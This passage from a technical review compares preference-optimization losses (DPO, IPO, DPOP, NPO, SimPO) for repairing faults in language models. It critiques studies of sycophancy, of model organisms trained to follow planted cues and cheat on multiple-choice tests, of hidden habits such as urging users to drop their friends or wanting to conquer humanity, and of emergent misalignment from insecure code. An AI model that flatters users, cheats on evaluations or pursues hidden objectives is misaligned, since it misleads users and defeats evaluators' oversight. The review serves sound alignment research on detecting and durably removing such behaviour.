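Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Both responses lose probability below it and gain probability above it. IPO and DPO push equally hard on the two responses, so $d_w/d_l$ is always 1. Three invented pairs show what happens when $\rho$ is 0.8 and both pushes are 1.

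| Length of preferred gradient | Length of dispreferred gradient | Change in preferred | Change in dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.20 | −1.05 |
| 1.5 | 1 | +1.05 | +0.20 |

The margin grows in every row, but only the first pair shows the intended result, in which the preferred response gains probability and the rejected one loses it. With equal pushes, this requires the longer gradient to be at most $1/\rho$ times the length of the shorter one, which is 1.25 times here. As the responses become more alike, $\rho$ approaches 1 and the range of length ratios that meet this condition narrows toward 1.

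When a pair is below IPO's target, a small IPO step moves the probabilities of its two responses in the same directions as a DPO step from the same weights. The target can limit displacement by ending this movement sooner. The token-averaged version of IPO differs because its ratio $d_w/d_l$ equals the length of the dispreferred response divided by that of the preferred one.

Chen, Wu and colleagues found that DPO and IPO often lowered the probability of both responses when they trained Pythia-2.8B. CPO, which adds a term that rewards the preferred response, sometimes raised both. They then rescaled the two pushes during training to keep their ratio at $\lVert s_l\rVert/\lVert s_w\rVert$, the middle of the band. The same rescaling would change the second pair in the table by +0.24 and −0.37. In their runs, rescaling more often preserved the preferred response's probability while lowering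 the other's.

Their benchmark comparison does not include IPO. For DPO, rescaling raised Mistral-7B's average score from 24.3 to 36.4, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 44.8 to 45.3. The large gain came from fixing a run that had failed, so it is little evidence of how rescaling affects runs that already work.

### Why the lost probability need not return

The gradients explain how a preferred response can start to lose probability, and *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) explains why the loss may never restore it. Adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves a contrastive loss unchanged, a property the paper calls likelihood underdetermination. After ordinary fine-tuning, both responses are much more probable than meaningless text, so general forgetting tends to lower them. Once the difference between their log-probabilities is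 large enough, DPO's gradient is almost zero and does little to raise either one.

Guo and colleagues prove that the DPO loss, taken over all possible responses, has the same gradient as the sum of two parts. One part raises the probability of responses that win more than half their comparisons and lowers it for those that win fewer. The other is a regulariser that keeps the model near its reference and doesn't depend on which response won. Ordinary training calculates the regulariser only for the recorded pairs, so a shift that both responses share doesn't change the regulariser.

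With the full regulariser, the best solution multiplies the probability of every unrecorded response by the same constant $C$. It multiplies the probability of preferred responses by more than $C$ and that of dispreferred responses by less. With one pair per prompt, the preferred response must gain probability, because it has the largest multiplier and the probabilities must still add up to one.

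Nobody can calculate that regulariser over every possible text. Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, treats all unrecorded responses as one combined response, whose probability is whatever the recorded ones leave over. For long texts, that remainder is almost 1 both before and after training, so the added comparisons mainly hold each recorded response near its reference probability. PRO cannot distinguish a useful correction from an evasion within the combined response, so sampling is still necessary.

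On Pythia-6.9B with a $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO's answers became much longer during training and its win rate fell substantially, while PRO's length and win rate stayed steady. PRO also raised the probability of preferred responses. Longer answers alone do not prove underdetermination, because KTO, which scores responses individually instead of contrasting them, also doubled its average length, from 114 to 236 tokens. Guo and colleagues did not test IPO, although its loss, like DPO's, stays the same when the log-probabilities of both responses shift by the same amount.

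### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy in 2024. DPO-Positive, or DPOP, subtracts a penalty from the margin when the preferred response falls below its reference probability:

$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda\max(0, -\Delta(y_w))\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier Sydney example, runs A and B both had a margin of 5, but the correction had gained 2 in run A and lost 2 in run B. With $\lambda$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is now lower for A (0.47) than for B (0.55).

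While DPOP's penalty is active, the loss pushes on the preferred response $1 + \lambda$ times as hard as on the other. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) writes the case of $\lambda = 1$ as a log-ratio that counts the preferred response twice. In the second invented pair above, a ratio of 2 lies just above the band, so both responses would rise until the preferred one regained its reference probability. The penalty then switches off and the ratio returns to 1. DPOP is therefore better at stopping the preferred response from losing probability than at making a rare correction common.

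The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Polish language model whose developers chose DPOP after trying several methods. According to the report, DPOP has an advantage over DPO on pairs that differ by only a few edits. That is a doubtful rule for choosing DPOP, because Razin and colleagues found that edit distance did not predict displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links displacement to pairs that are similar by measures that depend on the model.

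*Rethinking DPO* (2025) is more critical of DPOP. The loss can still reach its minimum if the rejected response's probability goes to zero while the preferred response keeps any probability above zero, because a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability outweighs any finite penalty. In the paper's experiments, rejected responses still dominated DPOP training, which could make responses unlike the training data more probable.

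*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* also calls its method DPOP, but that method has no term that protects the preferred response.

### When a fall is harmless

A preferred response can lose probability as part of normal learning. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises a response's probability only if the response wins more often than the current model implies. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons should lose probability if the model implies 75%. But in a repair, the correction wins every recorded comparison, so this cannot explain why it loses probability. A more likely cause is similarity between the two responses or interference from other pairs.

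Never lowering the probability of bad responses would also be a mistake. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared methods that only make good responses more probable with methods that also make bad ones less probable, including DPO and IPO. The second group generally did better, especially when the best responses started out improbable, as corrections usually do in a model with a strong habit.

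Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement is often benign in general instruction training, where DPO has improved many models. In their refusal experiment, preferred responses lost tens of nats whether refusals collapsed or rose. The harmful and successful runs differed in the kind of response that gained probability, not in how much the preferred responses lost. A developer can check which kind is gaining by sampling answers and by scoring a few reworded corrections alongside some evasions. If the reworded corrections gain probability while the paired one loses it, the displacement is probably harmless. If evasions gain, or the text loses fluency as it did in the blogger's sycophancy runs, it is harmful.

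The table applies these checks to a repair in which the margin is growing or has reached its target.

| Paired correction | Paired agreement | Sampled answers | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | More corrections | The repair is working; compare the two log-probabilities to check for inversion |
| Falls | Falls further | More corrections, in other words | Harmless displacement |
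| Falls | Falls further | More evasion, broken text or false agreement | Harmful displacement; check for similar pairs |
| Rises, then falls | Falls | Good early, worse later | Displacement set in during training; test earlier checkpoints |
| Rises | Rises less | Agreement still common | The push on the correction also raises the agreement |
| Rises | Falls | No change in behaviour | Training changed the paired wordings but not the habit |

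## Judging a run with a paired loss: sycophancy and hidden objectives

No published experiment seems to apply both IPO and NPO to the same model and behaviour. The closest comparisons come from unlearning research and use DPO as the paired loss.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the usual set-up for unlearning with DPO, in which the forget-set answer is dispreferred and a refusal such as "I don't know" is preferred. The paper tests NPO, SimNPO and DPO, but not IPO, and pairs each method with two kinds of retain loss.

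*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) compares NPO and DPO with the same retain losses. Some of the test questions concern real authors, whom the model should still know. On one measure, NPO scored 0.915, 0.924 and 0.935 in three groups of runs, while DPO scored 0.926 in the first group and 0.005 in the other two. DPO's scores on some other measures held up. A model that had learned to answer "I don't know" to nearly everything would produce this pattern. If that is the explanation, DPO overcorrected by teaching its preferred response far too broadly.

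For IPO as a repair method, the most detailed evidence is one blogger's set of runs on one model.

### Four IPO runs on a sycophantic Qwen3-8B

In *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model*, the blogger trained the sycophantic Qwen3-8B model with IPO on 3,074 pairs of honest and sycophantic responses. An earlier post, *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It*, used the same pairs with DPO and with SimPO, which has no reference model. The blogger tried four IPO settings but ran the full evaluation only on the first, which set $\beta$ (called $\tau$ in the IPO formula) to 0.1.

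| Model | Overall sycophancy | Accepts direct suggestions | Gives up correct answers | Flattering feedback | Accuracy on neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.256 | 0.393 | 0.259 | 0.115 | 0.616 |
| Sycophantic | 0.467 | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.196 | not given |
| After DPO | 0.268 | 0.447 | 0.264 | 0.095 | 0.577 |
| After IPO | 0.281 | 0.417 | 0.257 | 0.170 | 0.466 |
| After SimPO | 0.176 | 0.275 | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.558 |

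The overall score matches the average of the next three columns, except in the SimPO row. IPO did slightly better than DPO on the first two columns, so its worse overall score comes entirely from the third, feedback, and mostly from feedback on mathematics. The IPO model gave sycophantic feedback on mathematics at a rate of 0.273, compared with 0.054 for the DPO model. On poems, the IPO model's rate was lower, at 0.027 compared with 0.238 for DPO.

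DPO and IPO brought overall sycophancy back to roughly its earlier rate, and SimPO reduced it further. On prompts where the user suggested a wrong answer, the SimPO model corrected 54% of the cases that the sycophantic model had got wrong. For example, one user thought "House, Hogline, Hacks, and Button" were terms from ice hockey. The DPO model agreed and invented a hockey meaning, while the SimPO model answered that the terms come from curling. The blogger gives no such count for IPO, so it is unclear how many prompts IPO inverted. The reported scores also don't show how often any of the models contradicts a user who is right.

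The fall in accuracy from 0.616 to 0.466 is the most serious result. Some of it may come from the training that made the model sycophantic, because 0.616 was the model's accuracy before that training. The DPO run is a fairer comparison, since it started from the same sycophantic model and ended at 0.577.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) suggests that IPO does not always reduce accuracy more than DPO does. In its tests of 1.5-billion-parameter models, with five random seeds per loss, IPO averaged 52.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and DPO averaged 49.8%. The difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points between seeds. The blogger's 11-point gap in accuracy is probably too large to be due to chance, but the gap of 0.013 in overall sycophancy could easily be.

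### The claim that IPO inverted the representation

The blogger also trained probes on the sycophantic model, one for each of its 36 layers. A probe is a simple classifier, used here to predict from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt whether the answer will be sycophantic. The blogger then applied these probes unchanged to the repaired models.

The resulting score, AUROC, is the chance that a probe ranks a random sycophantic case above a random honest one. A useless probe scores 0.5, and one that always gets the order backwards scores 0. The blogger also measured the cosine between the direction each model's own probe uses and the direction from the sycophantic model. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they are opposite.

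| Model | Score of the sycophantic model's probe | Cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 0.677 | 0.262 |
| After SimPO | 0.429 | 0.069 |
| After IPO | 0.365 | −0.038 |

The blogger concludes that the probe's ranking is inverted after IPO and that the IPO model encodes something closer to the reverse of sycophancy. The cosine of −0.038 gives little support for this, because it corresponds to an angle of 92 degrees, which means the two directions are almost perpendicular.

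The score of 0.365 is harder to interpret. An absent pattern would score about 0.5, and a score reliably below that means the old probe still carries information, in reverse. The blogger instead calls the old pattern "more absent" in the IPO model than in the SimPO model. The reported p-value of 0.995 does not establish whether the pattern is absent or reversed, because the test only checks whether the best layer scores higher than chance. If anything, such a high value is more consistent with a reversal, since it means that almost every random shuffle of the labels produced a better best layer.

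A reversal could also arise because the two models misbehave mostly on different kinds of prompt. The sycophantic model flattered bad arguments 39% of the time and wrongly approved mathematics 4% of the time, while the rates for the IPO model were 1.6% and 27.3%. If the probe's prompts included both kinds, a probe that had only learned to tell arguments from mathematics would rank the IPO model's behaviour backwards, even if nothing inside the model had been reversed.

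The measurements also vary between posts. SimPO scored 0.503 in the earlier post and 0.429 in the later one, a larger change than the 0.064 gap between SimPO and IPO. The IPO model's own probe reached 0.811, so its internal state still predicted its sycophancy well. The blogger acknowledges that a probe can show that a model contains information but not that it uses it. The results support the more limited claim that IPO left less of the old direction in place than DPO did.

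### The claim that the margin overshot its target

The blogger attributes the damage to IPO's margin reaching 35, when its target was 5, and to the squared loss then forcing further changes on the model. But the losses reported for two of the other runs are too small to have been computed from the logged margins.

| Run | $\beta$ | Learning rate | Target | Logged margin | Loss at that margin | Reported loss |
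|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.00002 | 5 | 35 | 900 | not given |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.00002 | 1 | 40 | 1,521 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.000005 | 1 | 19 | 324 | not given |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.000005 | 0.5 | 33 | 1,056 | 0.03 |

The reported loss is the average squared distance between the margin and its target, so the average margin can't differ from the target by more than the square root of the loss. In run 4 that limit is 0.17, which puts the average margin between 0.33 and 0.67. In run 2 the average margin is between 0.76 and 1.24.

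The likely explanation is that the loss averages log-probabilities over tokens, while the log shows the summed change multiplied by $\beta$. Dividing the logged margin by $\beta$ and by the number of tokens then gives the margin in the loss. For responses of about 100 tokens, this works well:

| Run | Summed margin | Margin per token | Share of target | Loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
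| 1 | 350 | 3.5 | 70% | 2.25 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 38 | 0.38 | 38% | 0.38 |
| 4 | 33 | 0.33 | 66% | 0.03 |

The calculated losses for runs 2 and 4 are close to the reported 0.06 and 0.03. The starting log-probability of the honest responses, −154, is also plausible for 100 tokens. On this reading, none of the four runs overshot its target on average, and the IPO loss was still pushing the margin wider when each run ended.

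The response length of 100 tokens is a guess. A shorter length would allow a small overshoot, but not one near a factor of seven. Published descriptions of IPO don't settle whether to expect averaging. *InfiFPO* (2025) states that IPO already includes length normalisation, while *RainbowPO* (2024) states that it has none. The blogger has published the code and metrics, so someone could check for averaging by recomputing the loss on a few pairs.

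If the loss averages over tokens, run 1 had a summed target of about 500 and was a much stronger intervention than the DPO run, even though both used a $\beta$ of 0.1. DPO's logged margin peaked at 7.13, or about 71 when divided by $\beta$, while IPO's reached about 350.

The log-probability of the honest responses fell by 102 during run 1, so that of the sycophantic ones must have fallen by about 452. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* notes that DPO typically widens the margin more by making dispreferred responses less likely than by making preferred ones more likely. In this IPO run, both became much less likely. The drop in accuracy may therefore have come from an extreme target, and a squared loss with a modest target might have done less harm.

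The milder settings did not solve the problem, however. The sycophantic model had a gap of 0.315 between its results on plain questions and under pressure. During training, the gap fell to 0.067 in run 1, but only to 0.218 in run 2 and 0.255 in run 3. Run 2 reached a summed margin of about 80, close to DPO's 71, but its gap stayed well above the final DPO model's 0.099. Run 3 was still far from its target after one pass over the data, so a longer run might have done better.

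SimPO has no reference model, so its logged accuracy is the share of pairs in which the honest response is more likely per token. At the lowest learning rate, where the model barely changed, this accuracy was 4%, so nearly all pairs began in the wrong order. At the highest learning rate, it reached 100% by step 130, so every pair had inverted by this per-token measure. IPO's logged accuracy can't show how many pairs have inverted, because it counts positive margins.

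### Hidden objectives and supervised training

A 2026 technical report on hidden objectives describes ongoing tests of what paired training does to a much stronger habit. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20B to follow a cue in multiple-choice questions instead of working out the answer. The cue was a piece of grading code, a block of metadata or the opinion of an invented authority. After this fine-tuning, the models followed the cue in 98.5% to 100% of cases.

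The developers then tried several methods to remove the habit. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers lowered the rate by an average of 83 percentage points across nine combinations of model and cue. DPO lowered it by 0 to 4 points in eight of the nine and by 68 in the ninth. They did not test IPO or NPO.

The report attributes DPO's failure to "margin saturation", in which the loss becomes small before the behaviour changes. Suppose the model gives the cued answer with a probability of 99.99% and the correct one with a probability of 0.001%, a log-odds bias of 11.5 towards the cued answer. With a $\beta$ of 1, a margin of 5 reduces the DPO loss to 0.007, leaving little gradient to change the model further. The correct answer is now 148 times as probable as before, but its probability is still only about 0.15%.

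Supervised training does not slow down at that point. Its loss on the correct answer starts at 11.5 and is still about 6.5 when that answer's probability reaches 0.15%. The loss approaches zero only when the model gives the correct answer nearly every time. In a multiple-choice question, this leaves almost no probability for the cued answer, because the probabilities add up to one.

Saturation is a less convincing explanation for small values of $\beta$. The developers tried DPO with $\beta$ at 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and with 2, 5 and 10 passes over the data, for three combinations of model and cue. In 35 of the 36 settings the habit did not weaken, and in the other it fell by 0.6 points. At a $\beta$ of 0.01, DPO still has three quarters of its initial push at a margin of 50, and a margin that large would reverse almost any preference between two letters. Saturation therefore can't be the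 whole explanation. The learning rate may have been too low, or the pairs may have contained wordings the model rarely used. According to the report, DPO never uses the model's actual answers during training.

The report gives a DPO loss for GPT-OSS-20B that falls from 1.59 to −7.70. The standard DPO loss starts at 0.69 and can't fall below zero, so the developers must have used a different loss or plotted a different quantity. This discrepancy affects three of the nine DPO results, including the only success. GPT-OSS-20B also followed the cues in 88.5% to 98% of cases before the developers trained it to do so, so those runs mostly tested the removal of a behaviour the model already had.

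The six results on the smaller models don't depend on that loss curve, and DPO failed in all of them. On Qwen3-4B, supervised training left the habit at 26% to 34%, statistically indistinguishable from the rate in a model that never had it. The report calls this erasure, but the matching rates show only that the model returned to its earlier behaviour, not that it lost the internal pattern behind the habit.

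The developers also tested whether further training on ordinary questions would bring the habit back. Supervised training reduced it further, even after DPO had failed, from 88.7% to 36.1% on average. Further DPO training raised it slightly, but in the one case where DPO had worked, it rose from 31.0% to 90.5%.

This setup favours supervised training. The repair data used the same kind of question and the same cues as the original fault, but with correct answers. The developers acknowledge that in practice a developer would often not know what had caused the fault. Many of the experimental conditions also had only one to three random seeds.

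The same experiment allows a rough prediction for IPO. The developers sampled eight answers to each of 30 prompts from the faulty Qwen model at a temperature of 2, which halves the differences in log-probability between answers. All 240 answers followed the cue, so the chance of any other answer was probably below about 1.25%, which corresponds to a bias of at least 8.7 at the normal temperature. By the condition Chen and colleagues prove, IPO with a target of 5 would reach zero loss on a pair like this with the cued answer still more likely. To make the other answer more likely, $\tau$ would have to be below about 0.057.

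The blogger's later work on Qwen3-8B suggests the opposite about supervised training. In *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*, a 72-billion-parameter model rewrote the sycophantic model's answers to follow seven rules against flattery. Supervised training on the rewritten answers left overall sycophancy at 0.348, while a contrastive method using the same data lowered it to 0.166. This may be because the blogger's model writes open-ended answers, so making one honest wording more probable takes little probability from any particular flattering one. In a multiple-choice question, the added probability must come from the other options. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this, and neither justifies a general ranking of supervised and paired training.

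### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

A paired loss can also create the behaviour that a developer wants to remove. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They asked factual questions that every model in the study could answer, then had the user object without naming another answer. The model changed a correct answer 12.5% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 31.6% of the time after DPO.

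The DPO data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was the preferred one in only 10.6% of cases. Blank and colleagues found that the main cause was the choice of models used to write the responses. For about half the dataset, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the preferred responses and a small one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the dispreferred ones. On the same test, the large model showed the behaviour 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. OLMo appears to have learned this difference from DPO training, along with the difference in quality.

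They tested this by training further models on responses from other pairs of writers. The log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. When they swapped the preferred and dispreferred labels in the original pairs, sycophancy fell to 0.6%.

Two other results count against reading that figure as a complete repair. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the model with swapped labels still agreed with it 81.7% of the time. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the model with the original labels, though some of this drop came from long answers that the test cut off before the model named an option. The sycophancy test also contains only questions that the model first answered correctly, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

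Blank and colleagues then trained OLMo with six other contrastive losses, and all of them produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Supervised training on the preferred responses alone raised the sycophancy rate only to 21.3%. This suggests that the comparison between responses caused much of the increase.

One of the six losses is labelled IPO, with a rate of 42.4%, but it is probably not the IPO described here. The paper cites Garg and colleagues' *IPO* (2025), an unrelated method that uses a language model's likelihoods to decide which response is better. The listed settings match neither that method nor the IPO of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. They include `cpo-alpha`, set to 1, which suggests the loss is CPO. *RainbowPO* explains that CPO drops the reference model and adds the ordinary prediction loss on preferred responses.

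The run may therefore have combined a squared loss with these two features of CPO. Without a reference model, the target would apply to the log-ratio of the two responses itself, so at zero loss the preferred response would be more likely than the rejected one, whatever the original bias. This would remove the condition under which ordinary IPO stops short of inversion.

The 42.4% rate also needs care because the test could not extract an answer from 27.2% of this model's second replies and left them out. If those replies were spread evenly over the different objections and the model gave in on none of them, the rate would be about 31%, close to DPO's. The 44.1% rate for another loss, ORPO, is more reliable because almost none of its replies were unreadable.

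In repair pairs, the writer of each response matters as well as its content. If a large model writes all the corrections and the faulty model writes all the agreements, training on the pairs also teaches every other difference between the two models. Blank and colleagues recommend using writers with similar levels of sycophancy. Removing suspicious pairs afterwards did not help in their experiments, even when they removed 60,000, because the signal was spread across the dataset.

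### Switching labels in OLMo 2

Removing pairs worked better for a different fault. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) found that OLMo 2 7B sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The model almost never did this before DPO training, but did so in 7.63% of test responses afterwards.

They traced the behaviour to pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the dispreferred one refused. To find such pairs, they calculated how the model's internal state differed between harmful and harmless answers to the test requests. They then ranked all 378,341 training pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's two responses matched that difference. In separate runs, they removed the top-ranked pairs or switched their labels, then repeated the DPO training from the earlier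 version of the model.

| Change to the data | 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove top-ranked pairs | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Switch top-ranked pairs | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| Remove random pairs | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |
| Switch random pairs | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |

With 30,000 pairs, removal cut the harmful rate by 63% and switching cut it by 78%. Switching may do better because it trains the model towards refusal, whereas removing a bad pair only stops that pair from training it towards compliance. However, switching was less effective than removal with 3,000 or 12,000 pairs.

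Switching 30,000 random pairs also cut the harmful rate by 35%, so some of the benefit did not depend on finding the right pairs. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by a similar amount in both cases, from 72.5% to 68.2% after switching the top-ranked pairs and to 68.5% after switching random ones. Removing 30,000 top-ranked pairs left it at 72.9%. Switching probably lowered accuracy because many of the switched pairs had been labelled correctly, so the model learned to prefer worse answers.

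Xiao and Aranguri also measured refusals of safe requests, a direct test for overcorrection. The refusal rate rose from 6.8% to 9.2% after removal and to 11.2% after switching, although the margins of error are large.

A developer who can retrain from an earlier version may not need to switch labels. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs slightly differently, identified the four source models that contributed most to the problem, and removed every pair involving them. The harmful rate fell to 1.17%, lower than in any label-switching run, and GSM8K accuracy was 74.2%.

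## Judging a run that only penalises: what replaces the behaviour and whether it returns

After a run that only penalises bad responses, the training log shows just that those responses have become less probable. To judge the repair, a developer has to read what the model writes instead and test whether the behaviour returns when someone trains the model further or compresses it.

### NPO on a behaviour that has not yet appeared

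In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) used NPO on behaviours instead of facts. They first trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 generated documents about an invented character with two habits, mixed with about the same amount of ordinary web text. The three characters were Ducky, who explains science in the style of a rubber duck and urges people to give up their human friends; Quanquer, who is fascinated by quantum physics and wants to conquer humanity; and Acaciawl, who loves owls and acacia trees.

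After this training, none of the model's test responses showed any character's second habit. Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs that showed only the first habit, such as rubber-duck explanations. The second habit now appeared in 49% to 93% of responses, depending on the character. A model that had not trained on the documents did not acquire the second habit from the same pairs.

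In a further experiment, they ran NPO between these two stages. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the forget set, 1,000 questions that invite the second habit, each with an answer that shows it. For Ducky, a user describes trouble with a friend, and the answer advises dropping the friend and relying on the assistant. NPO ran for 50 updates of 16 examples with a $\beta$ of 0.1, less than one pass over the set. The later fine-tuning still taught the first habit, which appeared in 98% to 100% of responses, but the second habit stayed at 0% for all three characters.

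The second habit was also at 0% before NPO, so this experiment tests whether NPO can prevent a habit rather than remove one. It is still a useful test of durability, because this kind of later fine-tuning would otherwise have brought the habit out. Hahm and colleagues did not try to train the habit back in directly. With 100 responses per character, a true rate of up to about 3% could still give a count of zero, and those responses came from only ten questions.

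The results don't show what replaced the second habit. A judge model labelled each response as showing the habit, not showing it or refusing, and only the first label counted, so sensible answers, refusals and broken text would all give a rate of 0%. The high rate of the first habit shows that the final model could still write coherent answers, but the fine-tuning may have repaired damage that NPO had caused. Such damage is plausible because the model almost never gave answers like those in the forget set, and NPO does not limit squeezing when a response was rare from the start.

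The method also requires the developer to know the unwanted habit in advance, which is why Hahm and colleagues call the result a proof of principle. The habit can be hard to discover. When they fine-tuned the Quanquer model on an interest in chemistry instead of quantum physics, the wish to conquer humanity appeared in only 10% of responses.

Habits can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents that linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky as a birthday present for classmates. After training on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses, although no document mentioned both the style and the whisky recommendation. They did not test whether NPO on the friendship habit would also prevent the whisky one. Without any fine-tuning, system prompts that asked for the first habit produced the second in 45% to 56% of responses, so a developer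 could use such prompts to look for hidden habits before building a forget set.

### A rate near zero in a broken model

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to remove two behaviours that models already showed. They judged each method by how rare the behaviour became, how well the suppression lasted under further training, and how much general capability remained. Gradient ascent was the only punitive loss they tested, and they did not test NPO or DPO.

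Their first model organism cheats on multiple-choice questions, much like the models in the hidden-objectives report. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. In 80% of the questions, a cue pointed to a wrong option, for example by claiming that a senior researcher had chosen it. The example responses begin with normal reasoning, mention the cue partway through and end with the wrong option. The exploit rate is how often the model switches to the wrong option when the cue is present, counting only questions it answers correctly without a cue.

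For most methods, the suppression data was 1,000 other questions with cues, each paired with sound reasoning and the correct answer. Gradient ascent instead raised the loss on 500 cheating examples and lowered it on questions without cues, with the lowering weighted five times as heavily. It therefore never trained on a correct answer to a question with a cue.

| | Qwen3-4B: accuracy without cue | With cue | Exploit rate | GPT-OSS-20B: accuracy without cue | With cue | Exploit rate |
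|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% | 57.5% | 43.0% | 26.1% |
| Cheating model | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% | 45.5% | 14.0% | 70.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 39.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 56.8% | 31.8% | 44.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.4% | 45.6% | 3.9% | 57.2% | 51.1% | 5.9% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 1.3% | 74.8% | 56.1% | 50.8% | 6.6% |
| GRPO after supervised fine-tuning | 40.8% | 41.6% | 1.3% | 56.0% | 48.6% | 7.2% |
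| PEARL | 49.7% | 48.1% | 1.6% | 58.7% | 55.4% | 2.0% |

Gradient ascent gave Qwen3-4B the lowest exploit rate in the table, but the model's accuracy on questions with cues was 0.7%. The questions have at most ten options, so random guessing would score at least 10% on average. Without a cue, the model answered about 79 of the 200 test questions correctly. When the cue was added, at least 97% of its responses to those 79 questions contained neither the correct answer nor the planted one. He et al. note that gradient ascent made the responses incoherent.

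Accuracy without a cue fell much less, from 46.8% to 39.5%, so a test on neutral prompts alone would have missed most of the damage. It may have fallen less because the retain data protected only questions without cues. For sycophancy, the equivalent of accuracy with a cue would be how often the model corrects users who are wrong.

On GPT-OSS-20B, gradient ascent almost restored the original accuracy without a cue, but it lowered the exploit rate only to 44.7%, well above the original 26.1%. He and colleagues list a single set of gradient-ascent settings for the cheating models, so similar training apparently went too far on the other model and not far enough on this one.

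NPO might have damaged Qwen3-4B less, because on long responses like these reasoning traces its gradient shrinks after only a small drop in each token's probability. The same early slowdown could have left even more cheating in GPT-OSS-20B.

### Methods that also train a replacement

Supervised fine-tuning reduced cheating to well below its original rate in both models. On Qwen3-4B, it also raised accuracy with a cue from 9.7% to 45.6%, close to the model's accuracy without one. Correct answers had therefore replaced most of the lost cheating.

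GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Here, a correct answer received +1 and the planted answer −1. If every sampled response gives the planted answer, all receive the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from, which is how He and colleagues explain GRPO's failure on Qwen3-4B. One pass of supervised fine-tuning beforehand fixed this but left accuracy at 40.8% when no cue was present.

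PEARL, which He and colleagues developed, extends GRPO by starting some responses partway through a recorded cheating response and rewarding the model for recovering from there. It had the best accuracy on both models, with and without cues, but in these runs it used up to three times as many sampled responses as GRPO.

### Whether the behaviours came back

He et al. then trained the repaired models on either more cheating examples or 6,000 ordinary maths and coding problems with worked reasoning. The table gives exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

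| Method | After the repair | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

On Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL after training on 2,000 cheating examples. After training on the ordinary examples, all three methods ended with cheating rates between 4.0% and 5.2%. The failed GRPO model had started that training at 74.8%, so the ordinary examples must have removed most of its cheating. The low final rates are therefore weak evidence of how durable the repairs were.

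For gradient ascent, He and colleagues report that training on cheating examples made the responses coherent again, and that the exploit rate then kept rising as they added more of these examples.

The second model organism misbehaves without a trigger. He et al. fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws, after which 29.5% of its responses to open-ended questions were misaligned. For example, it suggested expired medicines to a bored user. Gradient ascent penalised either the insecure code or the model's own misaligned responses. The other methods used 500 general safety questions with good answers, because there was no trigger to target. The table shows how often responses were misaligned after the repair and after renewed training on insecure code.

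| Method | After the repair | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never misaligned | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.28% | 9.41% | 14.09% |
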